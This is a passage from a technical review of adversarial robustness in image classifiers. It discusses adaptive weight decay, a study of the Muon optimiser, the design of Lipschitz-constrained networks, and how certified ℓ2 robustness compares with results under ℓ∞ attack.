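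Their theory predicts that smaller spectral norms reduce the gap between training and test error under attack. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) quote a later, tighter version of the bound in *S2O*. Its main term is proportional to the product of the layers' spectral norms divided by the margin. Rescaling the layers leaves that ratio unchanged, so limiting the norms reduces the bound only if the network keeps larger margins relative to its norms.

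### Adaptive weight decay

Ghiasi and colleagues' own method changes the strength of weight decay at every step. Ordinary weight decay pulls on the weights with a force proportional to their norm, however large or small the loss gradient is. Adaptive weight decay sets the coefficient to

λ = c × ‖G‖ / ‖W‖,

where G is the gradient of the loss, W holds all the network's weights and c is a constant. The pull towards zero is then always the same fraction of the gradient. With c = 0.022, a gradient norm of 2 and a weight norm of 10, λ is 0.0044. If the gradient norm falls to 0.5, λ falls to 0.0011.

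They compared this with the best fixed coefficient on six datasets, using an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Weight norm, fixed → adaptive | Clean accuracy, fixed → adaptive | Robust accuracy, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.6 → 7.1 | 84.3% → 87.1% | 45.2% → 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.3 → 13.4 | 60.2% → 61.4% | 22.5% → 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.6 → 15.0 | 47.9% → 48.5% | 16.7% → 19.7% |
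| SVHN | 102.1 → 5.4 | 92.0% → 93.0% | 44.2% → 47.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.4 → 9.1 | 84.0% → 85.4% | 78.7% → 79.2% |
| Flowers | 19.9 → 13.9 | 91.0% → 90.4% | 32.4% → 39.2% |

This is the best evidence that a form of weight control adds robustness beyond adversarial training alone. Both methods used early stopping, so the gain does not come only from preventing the decline late in training. The fixed method got up to twice as many tuning trials. Robust accuracy rose on all six datasets, which would be just significant under a sign test, although the gain on Fashion-MNIST was only half a percentage point.

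This result is weaker evidence that small norms are the cause. Raising a fixed weight decay coefficient also shrinks the weights, but in the CIFAR-10 sweep, raising it past the best setting lowered robust accuracy. The timing of the decay must therefore matter as well as the final norm.

Batch normalisation, which wide residual networks normally use, complicates the explanation further. In normalised layers, the effective learning rate is inversely proportional to the squared weight norm, according to van Laarhoven's formula. If the fivefold reduction in weight norm on CIFAR-10 applied equally to all layers, it would raise the effective learning rate by a factor of 25 at the same nominal rate. Ghiasi and colleagues tuned the decay, but testing this explanation would also require tuning the learning rate for both methods.

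A second experiment, on CIFAR-100, shows how much tuning the baseline matters. It switched to an optimiser called ASAM, which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Robust accuracy was 22.6% with the old fixed coefficient of 0.0005, 26.4% after retuning the coefficient to 0.00281, and 29.5% with adaptive decay. Without the retuning, the advantage of adaptive decay would have appeared to be 6.9 percentage points instead of 3.1.

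### Why robust networks often have larger norms

Several experiments found that robust networks have large norms, whereas they should have small norms if small norms caused robustness. Xiao and colleagues trained 88 VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and multiplied the Frobenius norms of each network's layers together. The product was consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, even when divided by the network's margin.

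Liang and Huang measured the ℓ∞ norms of individual layers in their four CIFAR-10 architectures, after ordinary training and after three kinds of adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks had norms comparable to or larger than those of the ordinarily trained networks, and much larger for ResNet and SENet. Adversarial training started from a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the rate in Liang and Huang's tests of ordinary training. If the ordinarily trained networks came from those tests, the learning rate may explain part of the difference.

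Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small weights cannot fit the attacked training images, so training has to find solutions with larger weights. They present this as a hypothesis that needs to be tested in larger experiments.

A one-dimensional example shows how training for robustness can make a classifier steeper. Suppose two training points of different classes are 1 apart, and training demands a score of +1 at one and −1 at the other. A straight line with a slope of 2 does this. If an attacker can move each point by 0.4, the score must be at least +1 within 0.4 of the first point and at most −1 within 0.4 of the second. It then has to fall by 2 over the remaining 0.2, which requires a slope of 10. The robust classifier is five times as steep, but only in the gap between the classes, where there are no images.

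The example depends on requiring scores of ±1. If scores of ±0.2 were enough, a slope of 2 would also suffice for the robust classifier. But the usual loss rewards larger scores, so adversarial training favors a steeper slope than a tight norm limit allows.

In networks with batch normalisation, the larger weight norms may have a less interesting explanation. Defazio's result implies that weight decay holds the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm near a fixed value in normalised layers. If attacked images produce larger gradients, the weights will settle at a larger norm whether or not the task requires a steeper function. Neither study separates this effect from the one that Xiao and colleagues propose.

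Robust networks can have larger norms, so low norms are not necessary for robustness. This does not show that limiting norms is harmful. Testing that requires comparing adversarially trained networks with and without a limit, and Farnia and colleagues found gains from the limit when they did so.

### The Muon study

Muon seemed a promising optimiser for adversarial training because each of its steps has a known spectral norm and, with weight decay, the spectral norm of the weights stays below a guaranteed limit. In May 2026, Yan and colleagues compared it with AdamW and SGD (plain gradient descent on small batches) across several architectures. They trained the networks against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, choosing one of the two at random for each batch. The table gives the share of test images classified correctly under all of the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, first at the checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ robustness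 and then at the end of training.

| Network | Muon, best → last | SGD, best → last | AdamW, best → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 39.27% → 37.83% | 40.37% → 35.07% | 36.53% → 32.38% |
| Wide ResNet, 48 million weights | 37.89% → 37.09% | 37.74% → 31.36% | 37.15% → 34.99% |
| Wide ResNet, 193 million weights | 39.15% → 11.10% | 36.51% → 33.26% | 34.65% → 34.63% |
| Vision transformer, 86 million weights | 27.03% → 19.15% | 29.62% → 24.80% | 12.02% → 13.53% |
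| Vision transformer, 303 million weights | 28.18% → 21.64% | 32.50% → 26.64% | 11.23% → 10.59% |

Muon did not consistently reduce robust overfitting compared with SGD. On PreActResNet-18, a small residual network, Muon lost 1.4 points between the two checkpoints, while SGD lost 5.3 and AdamW 4.2. Muon also lost less than SGD on the smaller wide network, but it lost more on the other three. Its collapse on the largest convolutional network came from the ℓ1 attack, since accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack alone fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%. On ImageNet, in a test with 2,000 images, accuracy fell from 16.2% to 2.5% with Muon and from 20.2% to 7.8% with SGD.

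The study's decay coefficient of 0.0005 limits each layer's norm to about 2,000, a ceiling too high to explain Muon's good results alone. Yan and colleagues logged the largest layer norms in three architectures and found values between about 1 and 55. They describe these as three to four orders of magnitude below the ceiling. The ceiling is only about 40 times the largest value, though that still leaves every layer well below it.

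The measured norms do not predict robustness either. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW produced the smallest norms and also the lowest accuracy under attack. On the smaller wide network and the smaller transformer, it produced the largest norms.

Yan and colleagues suggest that the balance of singular values matters more than their size. On PreActResNet-18, the average ratio of a layer's largest to smallest singular value stayed near 5 with Muon, was similar with SGD, and rose to about 50 with AdamW. But three optimisers on one network cannot establish a cause, and the AdamW network was also worse on clean images. At the best checkpoint, it classified 66% of them correctly, against 79% with SGD and 77% with Muon. Of the images each network classified correctly, 55% were still classified correctly under attack with AdamW, against 51% with the other two. This suggests that AdamW's low accuracy under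 attack reflects poor learning in general more than unusual sensitivity to attack. It does not show that AdamW is the most robust choice, because the measure favours networks that get only easy images right.

For networks trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, Yan and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracies of 46.71% with Muon, 44.11% with SGD and 42.47% with AdamW. These match their main results to the second decimal, although they say the main results came from Auto-PGD alone. Both could be correct only if the other attacks in AutoAttack found no further errors in any of the three networks. More probably, the two tables report the same evaluation, so the AutoAttack check needs repeating.

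Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which has no norm limit, reduced the late decline more consistently. SAM briefly moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Accuracy under all three attacks went from 40.6% at the best checkpoint to 40.5% at the last on the smaller wide network, and from 28.0% to 29.0% on the smaller transformer. SAM's best results on both networks were also higher than Muon's. SAM took about 12% longer in the one timing Yan and colleagues give.

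The study therefore supports replacing AdamW with Muon in adversarial training, but Muon's results against SGD were mixed. It is a weak test of norm control, because changing the optimiser changes the direction, size and timing of every step, and the norm limit never took effect.

### Why a Lipschitz network needs several parts

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the certified radius of an image is its margin divided by √2. This limit is easy to impose, but ordinary layers, activations and losses all make it difficult for the network to produce large margins within it.

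The first problem is shrinkage in the layers. A spectral limit of 1 caps the largest singular value and says nothing about the others. Suppose each of ten layers multiplies the difference between a cat and a dog by 0.7. After ten layers, only 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of the difference remains, and the margins are correspondingly small. Gradients shrink in the same way on their way back through the layers, which slows training. Orthogonal layers avoid this because all their singular values are 1, so they rotate or reflect their input without shrinking it. (A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must still discard some directions.)

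ReLU causes further shrinkage, as |x| illustrates. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute |x| by adding the positive part of x to the positive part of −x. If both layers must have a norm of at most 1, the weights in each must be divided by √2, and the result is |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope. No other choice of weights within the limit gives a steeper slope.

Sorting avoids the loss, as a network that computes |x| shows. If the first layer produces the pair (x/√2, −x/√2) and the activation sorts it in ascending order, the result is (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2). A final layer with weights (−1/√2, 1/√2) then gives exactly |x|, even though both layers have a norm of 1. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the vector's length, and it never increases the distance between two inputs.

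Liang and Huang describe two 2019 designs built from these parts. Anil, Lucas and Grosse combined norm-limited matrices with GroupSort, an activation that sorts values in small groups. Li and colleagues extended this to convolutional networks with BCOP, a method for constructing convolutions that are orthogonal as whole operations, not just as flattened kernels.

The third part is the loss. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot lower the usual cross-entropy loss by simply scaling up its logits. Suppose the correct logit exceeds each of the nine others by 2.5, which certifies a radius of 1.77. The network still assigns the correct class a probability of only 58%, so training keeps pushing the boundary away from this image, even if other images are much closer to the boundary.

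A margin loss can focus training on images whose margins are too small to certify. Certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a margin of 0.71, so the loss can penalise only margins below 0.71. Multiplying the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy has a similar effect, because the loss then falls almost to zero for images with large margins. Neither change affects how the certificate is calculated, because it uses the original logits.

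The margin loss, orthogonal layers and sorting activations depend on one another. In an unconstrained network, doubling the logits can easily satisfy a margin loss without adding robustness. Orthogonal layers with ReLU lose signal at every activation, and sorting cannot restore signal that ordinary norm-limited layers have shrunk. When all three are used together, the main remaining way to lower the loss is to move the decision boundary away from the images.

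This also makes it hard to use Lipschitz networks to test norm limits alone. Liang and Huang object that GroupSort and BCOP change how the network computes its output, so any gain might come from the new architecture. A fair test would train the same orthogonal, sorting network at several norm limits and adjust the loss so that changing the logit scale alone made no difference.

### Comparing certificates with attack results

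Liang and Huang ran AutoAttack on the best CIFAR-10 network that Li and colleagues had released. The network classified 72.2% of clean images correctly, but only 8.4% under ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained networks of the time reached 59.5% under the same attack. Liang and Huang take this as a reason to doubt that limiting norms does much for robustness.

The result is discouraging for anyone who needs protection against ℓ∞ attacks. But BCOP limits the network's sensitivity to changes measured in ℓ2, and an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can be very large in ℓ2. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the ℓ2 distance is 0.0314 × √3,072 = 1.74. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 would need a margin of √2 × 1.74 = 2.46 to certify an image at that distance.

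Few classifiers could resist every perturbation of length 1.74 on every image. In the sample of CIFAR-10 described earlier, the two closest images of different classes were 3.61 apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be 1.80 from each, which is barely enough. Adversarial training for ℓ∞ attacks is easier, because the classifier has to resist only those perturbations of length 1.74 that change each pixel by at most 8/255.

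The conversion is just as unfavourable in the other direction. A certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.65/255, which is less than one grey level. An ℓ2 certificate can therefore be correct and useful against ℓ2 attacks but guarantee almost nothing against ℓ∞ attacks at the usual limit.

The 8.4% is also higher than the almost zero accuracy of Liang and Huang's own norm-regularised networks at the same limit, though most of those networks were about 20 points more accurate on clean images.

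A fair comparison uses ℓ2 attacks with the same ε for both networks and reports each network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under a strong attack. Suppose a Lipschitz network has 60% certified accuracy and 65% accuracy under attack, while an adversarially trained network has 0% and 70%. The Lipschitz network's true robust accuracy is between 60% and 65%. The adversarially trained network's could be anywhere from 0% to 70%, although a strong and varied attack makes values near 70% more likely.

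Comparing 60% with 70% directly would hide what the Lipschitz network offers, which is a result that no future attack can lower.

Adversarially trained networks show the opposite pattern. They are highly accurate under attack, but their layer norms give no useful certificate. When Yan and colleagues trained their largest wide network on ℓ2 attacks with Muon, it correctly classified 91.1% of clean images and 70.1% of images under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5. If 20 successive layers had a spectral norm of 3, a moderate value within the range they logged in other networks, the product bound would be about 3.5 billion, and the certified radius would be close to zero for any realistic margin.
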